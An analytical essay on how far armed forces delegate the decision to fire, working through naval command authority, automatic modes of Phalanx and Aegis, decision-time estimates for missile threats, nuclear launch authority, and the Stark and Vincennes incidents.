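# How far to delegate the decision to fire: warships, automated defence and nuclear weapons

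## Who may fire, and what it means to delegate

Delegation means giving a lower commander, or a machine, the authority to make a decision that a higher authority would otherwise make. Armed forces delegate the decision to fire mostly because some attacks arrive too fast for senior commanders to respond. On 30 January 2024, for example, the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen, fired a cruise missile that came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds. Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that the ship destroyed it with Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To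 Destroyer*.

When a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, the crew has no time to ask anyone's permission to fire. The Phalanx gun has its own radar and computer, and Lendon calls it an automated system in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A person had still made a decision about the gun, either by approving the burst or by leaving it in automatic mode some time earlier. In that mode, a combat system fires at any target that meets criteria its crew set beforehand. Delegating to a machine always means deciding in advance like this, without knowing exactly what the machine will meet.

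Few people object to a gun protecting a destroyer like this. Nuclear weapons are more troubling because the argument from lack of time seems to apply equally to a nuclear-armed defence or a retaliatory strike. Whether it does depends on who holds the authority now, which decision a proposal would transfer, and how an adversary would react.

### The ladder of authority

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the people who carry out the order may not launch any on their own judgement. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how an order would be given and carried out. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the options. The command centre in the Pentagon would turn the president's choice into a coded message,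 and launch crews would check the codes and fire.

Authority over conventional weapons spreads much further down. Regional commanders, such as the head of Central Command, who directs American forces in the Middle East, serve under the president and the secretary of defence, and fleet commanders serve under them. These commanders move forces, pass down orders to attack and adjust the rules about when ships may fire, within limits that Washington sets. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, as the Navy's top officer in the region, ordered the Fifth Fleet into the Red Sea in late 2023. But when a CBS interviewer asked what the United States had done about the Iranian officers helping the Houthis aim, Cooper said this would be "a policy decision" and that the Navy's role was to be ready and to defend itself, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

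Commanders at these levels also make choices that affect many ships at once. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), three American naval officers, imagine a force whose staff receives warning of a missile launch and may have only minutes to respond. The staff has to settle two questions that no single captain can: whether the enemy has found one destroyer or the whole force, and whether to switch on radars that would help the defence but give away everyone's position.

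A captain can decide whether to shoot down something heading for the ship. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, reports that the destroyer USS Spruance launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets on its 2026 deployment and destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship missiles. A captain launches Tomahawks on orders from superiors, but needs no such order for self-defence, because American rules of engagement preserve every captain's right to protect the ship.

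Superiors can restrain a ship somewhat by setting its *weapon posture*, a standing instruction about how ready it keeps its weapons. A low posture makes an accidental shot less likely. *Weapon Postures & ROE*, a set of briefing notes from the 1990s, explains that a posture may slow the ship's response but does not limit its right of self-defence. The captain must raise readiness when the ship needs it and keep the immediate superior informed. In its manual on ship organisation, the U.S. Navy (2012) likewise requires commanders to report any battle or action to their superiors. The superior is therefore told about the shot, often afterwards, but does not have to consent to it.

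Inside the ship, the captain usually delegates authority one step further. The decision to fire is made in the combat information centre ("combat centre" for short), the room where the crew gathers sensor data and directs weapons. The captain cannot be there day and night, so he or she names one or more tactical action officers, who take turns on watch. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older instruction sheet, describes this officer as the captain's representative for using the weapons and defending the ship. The captain makes the appointment in writing and usually includes authority to release weapons. The captain also decides how much latitude to give the officer, and can write down criteria for engaging a target or responses planned in advance. Below the tactical action officer, a weapons coordinator relays firing orders to the missile and gun teams but has no authority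 to originate them.

The machine comes last in the chain of delegation, and only if a person puts it there. Phalanx can decide to fire over the last mile or so, and Aegis, the combat system that links a destroyer's radars and missiles, can do so at longer range. Entering criteria into a computer is like giving a watch officer written criteria, in that both are instructions for a situation that has not happened yet. But the officer may notice something the captain did not foresee and hold fire.

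*The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of the Navy's regulations, holds captains responsible for the safety of the whole command even after they delegate authority. If a captain delegates to an officer on watch, at least two people can answer for a bad shot, but if the captain delegates to a machine, only the captain and perhaps whoever entered the settings can.

### Three different decisions to fire

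"The decision to fire" can mean three things, and a good argument for delegating one of them may be a terrible argument for another.

A *conventional interceptor* is a missile or shell without a nuclear charge, fired at an incoming weapon or aircraft. Most mistakes with interceptors only waste money. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that the Navy's surface-to-air missiles cost up to $4 million each and are sometimes fired at drones that could cost about $10,000. The serious mistake is shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

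A *nuclear weapon used in defence* is a nuclear warhead fired at attacking missiles, bombers or submarines. The American military once made serious plans to use such weapons. Until 1992, Knight-Boyle notes, the commander of North American air defence had authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons over American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. This is *predelegation*, in which a leader authorises a commander in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a new order. A burst high over an ocean might kill very few people, but the other side would still have to decide whether a nuclear war had begun.

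*Nuclear retaliation* is a strike on the attacker's forces or territory. If the supposed attack never happened, the retaliation is a first strike. Land-based missiles could leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive an order, and once in flight they "cannot be disarmed or recalled", in Knight-Boyle's words.

| | Conventional interceptor | Nuclear weapon in defence | Nuclear retaliation |
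|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order it in the United States today | The captain, or an officer or machine the captain has authorised | The president | The president |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely after launch, but governments can contain the consequences | No, and the threshold stays crossed | No |
| Harm from firing by mistake | A wasted missile; at worst, the people aboard an aircraft | Possible damage to one's own side, and a possible nuclear reply | Up to millions of deaths, then a return strike |
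| Harm from wrongly holding fire | The ship and a crew of about 300 | Whatever the attacking weapon hits | Small if enough nuclear forces survive to retaliate later |

Proposals tend to focus on the bottom row of the table, where the case for speed is strong for an interceptor and weak for retaliation. The row above it also supports delegating interception more readily than retaliation, because the mistakes get worse from left to right.

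### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons classify them by whether a human can approve or stop their shots. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each shot. With a human *on* the loop, the machine starts the shots and a person can stop them. With the human *out* of the loop, a person can't approve or stop the shots in time.

A sailor watching Phalanx in automatic mode, with a switch that stops it, is on the loop only if there is time to use the switch. If the gun opens fire at a missile six seconds away and the sailor needs eight seconds to see that something is wrong, the sailor is out of the loop. A person in the loop may also have very little time. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS that the ship could detect a ballistic missile one to two minutes out, which left 9 to 15 seconds for the captain's own decision. In that time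 a captain can accept or reject what the crew and the computers recommend, but can hardly check it.

The American government has committed itself to the strictest of these arrangements for nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a 2025 pledge by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. Congress included in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 a statement of policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025) welcomes that agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command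 and Control* but calls the consensus behind it nonbinding. These commitments cover only nuclear weapons, so they do not prevent a captain from putting Phalanx in automatic mode.

### Deterrence, and what waiting costs

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. *Deterrence by denial* does this by making an attack likely to fail. A destroyer that shoots down nearly everything fired at it, for example, is a poor target. Denial does not always deter. By February 2024 the Navy had shot down more than 95 Houthi drones and missiles, but the Houthis kept firing. A defence that fails to deter can still be well worth having, because it protects the ship.

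*Deterrence by punishment* works by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, and nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. If the attack comes anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out may do nothing except provoke another attack.

That is why *credibility*, how strongly an adversary believes that the other side would carry out its threat, matters much more for punishment than for denial. Nobody doubts that a captain will try to shoot down a missile, but an adversary might well doubt that a president would order a nuclear strike knowing that it would bring retaliation. Some proposals to take humans out of the decision are meant to remove this doubt.

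*Second-strike capability* means having nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Shanahan describes mobile launchers and submerged missile submarines as the parts most likely to survive. A state that has such forces and can still get orders to them can wait before deciding whether to retaliate. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk. Much of that pressure comes from land-based missiles, which an attacker can destroy in their silos. That pressure is the reason for *launch on warning*, which means launching retaliation when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. A president willing to rely on the submarines is under less pressure, as long as the chain of command survives. The captain of the Gravely could not wait in this way, because the ship's gun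 had to stop the missile before it hit.

*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Hays sums up its purpose in the "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be usable without that order. Predelegation and automatic launch weaken "never" to improve the odds of "always", for instance when an attack has killed the president.

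### When a conventional defence becomes a nuclear matter

An American destroyer's interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, and automating them is often an ordinary naval matter, but the incoming missile might be nuclear. Some countries are developing missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Knight-Boyle points out that warning systems cannot detect which kind is on board. A miss could therefore be far worse than losing a ship. That Possibility strengthens the case for letting the interceptor fire quickly, but not the case for a fast nuclear reply, because the defender still does not know what the warhead is.

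Air defences may also share a base with nuclear missiles, in which case an enemy who wants only to knock out the air defences will appear to be attacking the nuclear force. Shared information creates a similar problem. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that a "staggering number" of conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. An error in one can spread to others. In a crisis, a radar track that a ship's computer has wrongly marked as hostile might become part of what a president hears about the enemy's intentions.

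An adversary may also mistake the defence for an attack. An interceptor built to hit long-range missiles is a large rocket. American warning satellites detect launches by the heat of the engines, and a rival's infrared satellites would detect an interceptor the same way, but the heat would not show what the rocket was for. Smaller weapons can also cause trouble if they kill the crew of an aircraft that was not attacking. These risks are relevant to current events. Hays lists large conventional exchanges between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, among the situations that the American command system, designed in the 1960s, was never meant to handle.

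Anyone judging a proposal to delegate the decision to fire needs to ask three questions separately for interceptors, for nuclear weapons used in defence and for retaliation. How far down must the authority go for the defence to work at all? Does delegating it make an adversary less likely to attack, or does it only make the shot faster? And how does it affect restraint, meaning the chance that somebody recognises a false alarm, questions an order or decides to wait?

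## Working out how much time there is to decide

How far down the authority to fire must go depends on how much time is left for the decision, and a simple subtraction gives a fair estimate of that. Start with the interval between the first moment anyone could detect the attack and the last moment when stopping it would still help. Then take away the time needed for everything except the decision:

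*decision time = (last useful intercept − first possible detection) − confirming the track − passing orders − the interceptor's flight*

Nuclear retaliation involves no interceptor, so the calculation uses the time crews need to launch the missiles instead of the interceptor's flight time. The deadline is when the missiles must have left their silos. In every case, the calculated time is an upper limit because it assumes that the sensors detect the attack as early as is physically possible.

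The time needed to decide depends on who decides and how much a computer helps. Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009), in *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, estimated that a sailor takes an average of 4 seconds to veto something the computer is about to do, 6 to approve its proposal, 15 to choose from a full set of options and 30 to decide without help. These figures are guesses. Reaching higher authorities takes much longer. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, allowed up to five minutes just to notify the president and get advisers on the line.

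### Sea-skimming missiles

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The distance at which it comes into view, in kilometres, is about

*4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)*

with both heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from the radius of the Earth, increased by a third because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 15 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 84 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 28.

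Suppose, using plausible round numbers, that the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away. They need 10 seconds to confirm the track and 5 to pass orders and launch, and their interceptor, averaging 600 metres per second, takes 8 seconds to fly 5 km. These steps take 23 seconds in total. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark after 67 seconds, which leaves 44 for the decision. A captain in the combat centre could decide in that time, or the tactical action officer could if the captain were asleep. The faster missile reaches the mark after 22 seconds, so nobody would have time to approve the shot, and even an automatic system would have to confirm the track about a second faster to destroy the missile in time.

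Andrews and colleagues started timing later. They assumed that a ship might notice a missile only when the missile's homing radar switched on, and they measured the time available from 8.7 nautical miles (16 km) away. From there a missile arrives in 59 seconds at Mach 0.8 (0.8 times the speed of sound), 32 seconds at Mach 1.5 and 16 seconds at Mach 3. They then simulated a ship that defends itself by jamming, with a human delay of zero to 30 seconds, and required an average response within 14 seconds to beat the Mach 3 missile. They concluded that the ship could tolerate 8 seconds of human delay in a light or moderate attack and 4 seconds in a heavy one, which is only enough time for a veto.

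The 4-second limit is less certain than it appears. In the heavy attack, the average response took 15.1 seconds with a 6-second delay but only 13.4 seconds with an 8-second delay. A longer delay should not shorten the response, so something else must have affected the results, and the team flagged the 6-second run as an outlier. The 14-second requirement is also based entirely on the fastest missile. A sailor working without help from the computer took about 27 seconds in a light attack, which is far too slow against a Mach 3 missile but easily fast enough against one flying at Mach 0.8, the speed the team thought most likely.

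Handing the decision to fire to a machine helps only if the machine is switched on and can detect the missile. Several ships have been hit for reasons that had little to do with who held the authority to fire. Andrews and colleagues recount that HMS Sheffield detected the Exocet missiles fired at it in 1982 only seconds before one struck. USS Stark's radar did not detect the two Exocets that killed 37 of its crew in 1987, and the crew had not readied its Phalanx gun. The Israeli corvette Hanit had its missile defences off when it was hit in 2006 because nobody expected Hezbollah to have an anti-ship missile.

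### Ballistic and hypersonic missiles

An anti-ship ballistic missile climbs high and comes down on the ship from above. The Houthis were the first to use one in combat. Vice Admiral Cooper told CBS, as quoted in the Palestine Chronicle, that the missile hits about 75 seconds after launch and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. That leaves about 60 seconds to detect and track the missile and for the interceptor to reach it. American captains have still made this decision themselves, repeatedly and successfully. The decision is harder when several missiles arrive together, or late in a long fight. Task & Purpose describes the crew of the destroyer USS Carney having "literal seconds" to detect a missile and choose how to engage it.

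Hypersonic missiles fly at Mach 5 or more, and some can manoeuvre in flight. Chuter (2017), in *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles*, reported an expert's view that they would give so little warning that defences with a human in the loop could not cope. Whether that is right depends at least as much on the missile's altitude as on its speed. A Mach 5 missile flying 5 metres above the sea would cross the 25 km from the radar horizon to the ship in about 15 seconds, leaving no time for a person to decide. For a missile at an altitude of 20 km, the horizon is about 600 km away, and the missile would need more than six minutes to cover that distance.

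A ship's radar may well fail to detect a small target at anywhere near that range. Suppose it first detects the missile at 150 km, and the crew wants to hit it 30 km out with an interceptor that takes 30 seconds to get there. The missile covers those 120 km in 80 seconds. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time and another 15 seconds for confirmation and orders leaves about 35 seconds to decide. If the missile manoeuvred, the crew would have less time, because they would take longer to work out where it was going. Still, this is more time than the Red Sea captains had.

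### Long-range missiles in boost phase

Intercontinental missiles are easiest to see in their boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when the engines are burning. An interceptor must hit the missile before it is moving fast enough for its warhead to reach the target.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works through the timing for two North Korean missiles. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. Satellites would detect it about 45 seconds after launch, and working out where to aim an interceptor would take another 20, so the defence could first fire at 65 seconds. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. The defence could fire at it after 45 seconds but would have to hit it by about 145 seconds to protect the whole country. The calculations assume that the defence fires as soon as it can, with no time set aside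 for a decision.

Waiting 30 seconds to decide whether to fire reduces the reach of a fast interceptor based at sea or on a drone by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. Even without the wait, there is hardly anywhere safe to base such interceptors against the Hwasong-18.

Interceptors in orbit avoid the basing problem, but most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment, so the defence needs a great many. To stop one Hwasong-18, it needs at least 1,600 if it fires immediately and 3,600 if it waits 30 seconds. Waiting shortens each interceptor's reach, and the area it can cover shrinks with the square of that reach. At the physicists' cost estimates, the extra interceptors would cost roughly $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheaper rockets may since have cut that by a factor of ten, but waiting would still more than double the number of interceptors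 needed.

Lamb (2026), in *Golden Dome*, a talk on the American plan for a nationwide missile defence, explained that the defence needs the 30 seconds to find out whether the rocket is a long-range missile or a satellite launcher, and whether it is a test or an attack. Adding 30 seconds for detection and 15 for the trajectory makes 75 seconds before anyone fires. If a Russian missile can reach Seattle after burning for 150 seconds, the interceptor has 75 seconds to reach it. If a submarine-launched missile needs to burn for only 100 seconds, the interceptor has 25, and Lamb calls interception in that time a practical impossibility. Adversaries can also shorten the burn. American engineers in the 1980s had designs that would finish burning in 60 seconds, before the defence had identified the missile.

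Faster computers would make little difference. Lamb's conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* gives 45 seconds as the earliest that even an automatic system could probably fire at a solid-fuel missile. No plausible arrangement would let the president decide in time. In Blair's timeline, the warning centres have until the fourth minute to report how confident they are that an attack is under way, and by then the Hwasong-18's engines have been off for more than a minute. At most, an officer at a console, with authority granted beforehand, could use the 30 seconds to veto the shot.

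### Nuclear retaliation

Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and missiles from submarines close to the coast take about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out minute by minute what would happen if the United States tried to launch its own land-based missiles before Russian ones arrived:

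- **Minutes 1 to 10:** Satellites detect the launch, the warning centres assess it, staff reach the president, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options.
- **Minutes 10 to 17:** The president deliberates.
- **Minutes 17 to 22:** The president gives the order and proves his or her identity. The Pentagon sends the launch message and the crews check it.
- **Minutes 22 to 27:** The land-based missiles leave their silos.
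- **Minutes 27 to 30:** Russian warheads begin to explode.

Blair estimates that the president has seven minutes to decide. Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, puts it at "at best 2-3 minutes", while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than 10 minutes. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, allows 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Blair's figure is the most useful because he lists the steps, so a reader can change one and see how the time left changes.

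In Blair's timeline, about ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the launch of the last land-based missile. If missiles from a submarine took 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide by minute 5, before the briefing. There would probably be no warning at all of an attack with the stealthy cruise missiles that Blair expects Russian submarines to carry.

But in this timeline, American submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the Russian warheads have landed. Their launch doesn't require a rushed decision in the first half-hour, provided that somebody can still send them an order.

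### Does too little time mean no human?

The table gives the results for all four kinds of attack. The naval figures use the assumptions above, and a different ship or interceptor would change them by some seconds.

| Threat | Time before subtractions | Left for the decision | How far down authority must go | Must a machine decide to fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 84 s | About 44 s | Captain or tactical action officer | No |
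| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | 28 s | None | Below any human, on the captain's prior authority | Yes |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile, Red Sea | About 75 s | 9–15 s | Captain if in the combat centre, otherwise tactical action officer | Not for one missile, but perhaps for several at once |
| Mach 5 missile, 5 m above the sea | 15 s | None | Below any human, on the captain's prior authority | Yes |
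| Mach 5 missile, 20 km up, detected at 150 km | 100 s | About 35 s | Captain or tactical action officer | No |
| Solid-fuel intercontinental missile in boost phase | About 115 s | None, or 30 s with over twice as many interceptors in orbit | Officer at a console, if there are 30 s | Yes, unless the defence includes the extra interceptors |
| Retaliation for an attack by land-based missiles | About 30 min | 2–10 min | President | No |
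| Retaliation for an attack from nearby submarines | About 15 min | None before impact, but much longer if surviving forces retaliate | President | No |

In three of these rows, a machine has to make the final decision, and all three concern interceptors. Even in those cases, there is no time for a human to decide only under particular assumptions about sensors and weapons, some of which a navy or government can change. Andrews and colleagues originally intended to remove the human altogether, but changed their minds because somebody had to tell friend from foe. Their simulation also suggests that removing the human may not achieve much. When they added guns and missiles to the jamming, the average response took 60 seconds with a 30-second human delay and 46 seconds with no delay.

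**Earlier detection** helps ships most. Raising the ship's radar from 15 to 30 metres would gain only about 7 seconds against the 900-metre-per-second missile. A radar on an aircraft 1,000 metres up would see the same missile from about 140 km away and gain more than two minutes, enough to wake the captain. A destroyer can use a carrier's radar aircraft only when it sails with the carrier, as Bahtic reports the Spruance did in the Abraham Lincoln's strike group in 2026. Sharing radar data also requires the other ships and aircraft to be close by and in contact. Andrews and colleagues complained in 2009 that networked sensors had done "remarkably little" to reveal sea-skimming missiles early.

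There is less time to gain against long-range missiles. Satellites already detect a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds after launch, so perfect detection could add only 30 seconds. The American Physical Society says machine learning might speed up the next step, estimating the trajectory, but nobody has worked out by how much. For retaliation, an extra minute of missile warning matters less than noticing days or hours earlier that an adversary is preparing to attack. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, recommends improving that earlier kind of warning so that advisers can prepare options before any missile is launched.

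**More layers of defence** let a human hesitate without losing the ship. If the captain takes a few more seconds to identify a contact, it may be too late to use the long-range missile, but a shorter-range missile or the Phalanx gun can still fire. The Gravely survived because it had that last layer, the Phalanx, which Ziezulewicz notes can fire 4,500 rounds a minute. Layers give no extra time to decide whether to fire the last weapon, so a sensible division is for people to control the outer layers and a machine the innermost one.

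Jamming and decoys make a good early layer of defence because they work quickly and do little harm if the contact turns out to be an airliner. But a decoyed missile can hit another ship. In 1982 British warships decoyed Exocets away from themselves, and the missiles hit the merchant ship Atlantic Conveyor instead, killing twelve of its crew.

Against intercontinental missiles, a further layer could attack the warheads during the 20 to 30 minutes they spend coasting through space. That is plenty of time for a human decision, but the defence then has to tell warheads from decoys. A speaker at CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* argued that the system would also give leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate. It might, if it worked well enough that a president could wait out a small attack. The decision to fire the boost-phase interceptors would still have to be made in seconds.

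**Approving a whole engagement beforehand** lets people make the decision while they have time to think. If warned that an attack is likely, a captain could authorise the combat system to fire for the next 20 minutes at anything coming from one direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed. This helps most against fast sea-skimming missiles and low-flying hypersonic ones, where there is no other way to involve a human. It would help less with intercepting missiles in their boost phase, because even if an officer switched the defence on during a crisis, a machine would still have to tell an attack from a test launch.

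If firing is approved beforehand, the most important fact, such as an airliner off its route, may appear after the approval. That is a good reason to keep approvals short and narrow, and to give someone a switch that stops the system at once. Approval beforehand also depends on somebody expecting the attack, which nobody aboard the Hanit did. For nuclear retaliation, it would save a few minutes but commit a president to a decision before anyone knew what had happened.

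**Forces that can survive a first strike** can remove the deadline for deciding, but only for retaliation. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch of the land-based missiles, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, adds that waiting lowers the chance of retaliating against a false alarm, though any explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe. Launching retaliation would not prevent that explosion, because the warheads would already be on their way.

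Chambers and colleagues agree that survivable forces relieve the pressure, but they advise against giving up the option of a prompt launch. They argue that a president might want to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy fires them, or to use American weapons before losing them or the means of sending orders. Destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired is a real reason for speed, and more American submarines would not remove it. But it is also a decision to escalate, and it is strange to hurry such a decision. The fear of losing the means to send orders is better founded, because submarines that cannot receive orders are no use for retaliation. The remedy, though, is to have communications and successors that survive the attack, and the study lists survivable forces and command links among the most important improvements.

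## Letting a warship's combat system fire by itself

A captain can approve a shot against the fastest sea-skimming missiles only in advance, through the settings of the ship's combat system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and the US Army's land-based Patriot air defence system as weapons that can work this way. All three have been used in combat, and the mistakes crews have made, with and without automatic fire, are the best evidence available on when to allow automatic fire.

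### From radar echo to intercept

At any time, 10 to 20 sailors are on watch in a warship's combat centre under the tactical action officer, according to Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. On an Aegis ship, the radars find a target, help guide a missile to it and then show whether the missile hit. Leading Edge's *Combat Systems Engineering & Integration* (2013), a Navy engineering magazine, depicts this as a closed loop. Going round it once takes six steps:

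1. **Detection.** The radar sweeps its beams across the sky and picks up an echo. One echo could be a missile, a wave or blowing sand, so the radar looks again at the same spot.
2. **Track.** The computer joins the echoes into a *track*, a numbered symbol with a position, course, speed and height. Other ships and aircraft send in their own tracks over a data network called Link 16, and the computers have to work out which tracks are the same object.
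3. **Identification.** A sailor or the computer labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The evidence is where it is, how fast it is moving, what signals it gives off and whether it answers *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a coded radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.
4. **Engagement order.** The captain or the tactical action officer orders the shot, and the weapons coordinator passes the order on.
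5. **Launch and guidance.** The missile flies towards the place where it should meet the target, while the ship sends corrections. Near the end, the ship points a narrow radar beam at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection.
6. **Assessment.** The radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming. The crew fires again, turns to another target or stops.

Most of the worst mistakes happen at the third step. An aircraft that does not answer IFF may be hostile, or its transponder or the ship's equipment may be broken. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 1991 training manual in which the Navy warned crews that their IFF equipment could well be faulty. The Navy still told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. That rule is sensible for a lone ship in a war zone but dangerous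 next to an aircraft carrier.

### Settings, criteria and ways to stop

The crew can let Aegis take over these steps a few at a time. The crew controls this by switching if-then rules, which the Navy calls *doctrine*, on or off. The first four rows below follow Kahn and colleagues.

| Setting | What the computer does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the tracks | Identify every track and order every shot |
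| Identification doctrines | Sends IFF queries within a chosen area, labels tracks, and deletes those that look like clutter | Order every shot |
| Auto SM (for "Standard Missile") | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fire every missile |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any target that meets the criteria | Stop the engagement, if there is time |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Searches, tracks and fires using the gun's own radar | Stop the gun, if there is time |

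The exact criteria are secret, but they are based on the same facts a sailor would use, such as height, speed, course and IFF replies. Every criterion trades one kind of mistake for another. A minimum speed of 400 knots would spare helicopters but let every propeller-driven drone through. A rule that the contact must come from the direction of the enemy's coast would protect aircraft arriving from elsewhere, but not a friendly jet returning from a raid on that coast.

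The captain decides which doctrines to switch on and can authorise the tactical action officer to change them. The natural time to switch them on is before the ship enters dangerous waters, or when intelligence warns of an attack. Nothing can fire at the lower weapon postures. Operators must first move the system into a more tactical mode, according to FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, a set of old Navy training slides.

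A captain who switches on Auto-Special at noon is deciding then how the ship will respond to a contact that appears at three o'clock, based on a guess about what will be in the sky by that time. Anyone reviewing a bad shot should therefore ask what the captain knew at noon and whether anyone rechecked the guess before three.

The crew can stop the system from firing by switching off the doctrine or blocking all launches. They can also order "cease fire", which forbids new shots but lets missiles already in the air continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also covers missiles in flight. The crew can destroy these missiles or, if they home on the ship's radar beam, stop guiding them. Shells from Phalanx can't be stopped once fired, because they arrive within a second or two.

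Phalanx is also the crudest of these systems. It judges a contact mainly by its movement and does not check IFF. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died, partly because the gun fires small shells over a short distance. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, and gives ship self-defence as an example. That is surely right for the last mile of a missile's approach, but it means accepting the risk of mistakes like the Jarrett's.

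### Stark and Vincennes

The strongest case for automatic fire is the attack on USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987. An Iraqi jet hit the frigate with two Exocet missiles while its Phalanx defensive gun was on standby. The crew had been tracking the jet and had radioed it to identify itself, but nobody expected an attack because Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States.

Setting the gun to fire automatically might have saved the 37 sailors who died. It might also have failed, because the gun was near the stern and the missiles came from forward, so the ship may have had to turn before the gun could fire. The captain also had reason for caution, since the Gulf was full of neutral ships, helicopters and airliners. But human control of a gun on standby provides no useful restraint if the crew does not notice the missile. The crew made the decision that mattered, about readiness,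 by assuming that Iraqi pilots would not shoot.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. While the ship was inside Iranian waters and fighting Iranian speedboats, they took Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues point out that the crew was under extreme stress. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the Stark had been hit only a year before.

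The Vincennes had Aegis, then the most advanced combat system at sea. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Congress and the Navy mainly blamed stress and what psychologists call *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it.

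*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A sailor had to work this out during a battle by comparing altitude readings from different times, in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam. He argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, and ended up shouting at his boss about it.

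There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. In a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the computer replaced the airliner's number with one that another American ship had entered, then gave the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they would have received the height of a plane that really was descending. This would explain better than stress alone why several people made the same error at once. But the crew may instead have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling height.

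The crew had four minutes between first seeing the airliner and firing, which is a long time in missile defence, but nobody used it to check the one fact that would have changed the decision. A narrow automatic setting might have done better, because criteria written for sea-skimming missiles would not have matched a climbing airliner. But if the criteria had covered any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, the ship might have fired even sooner.

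### Patriot in Iraq

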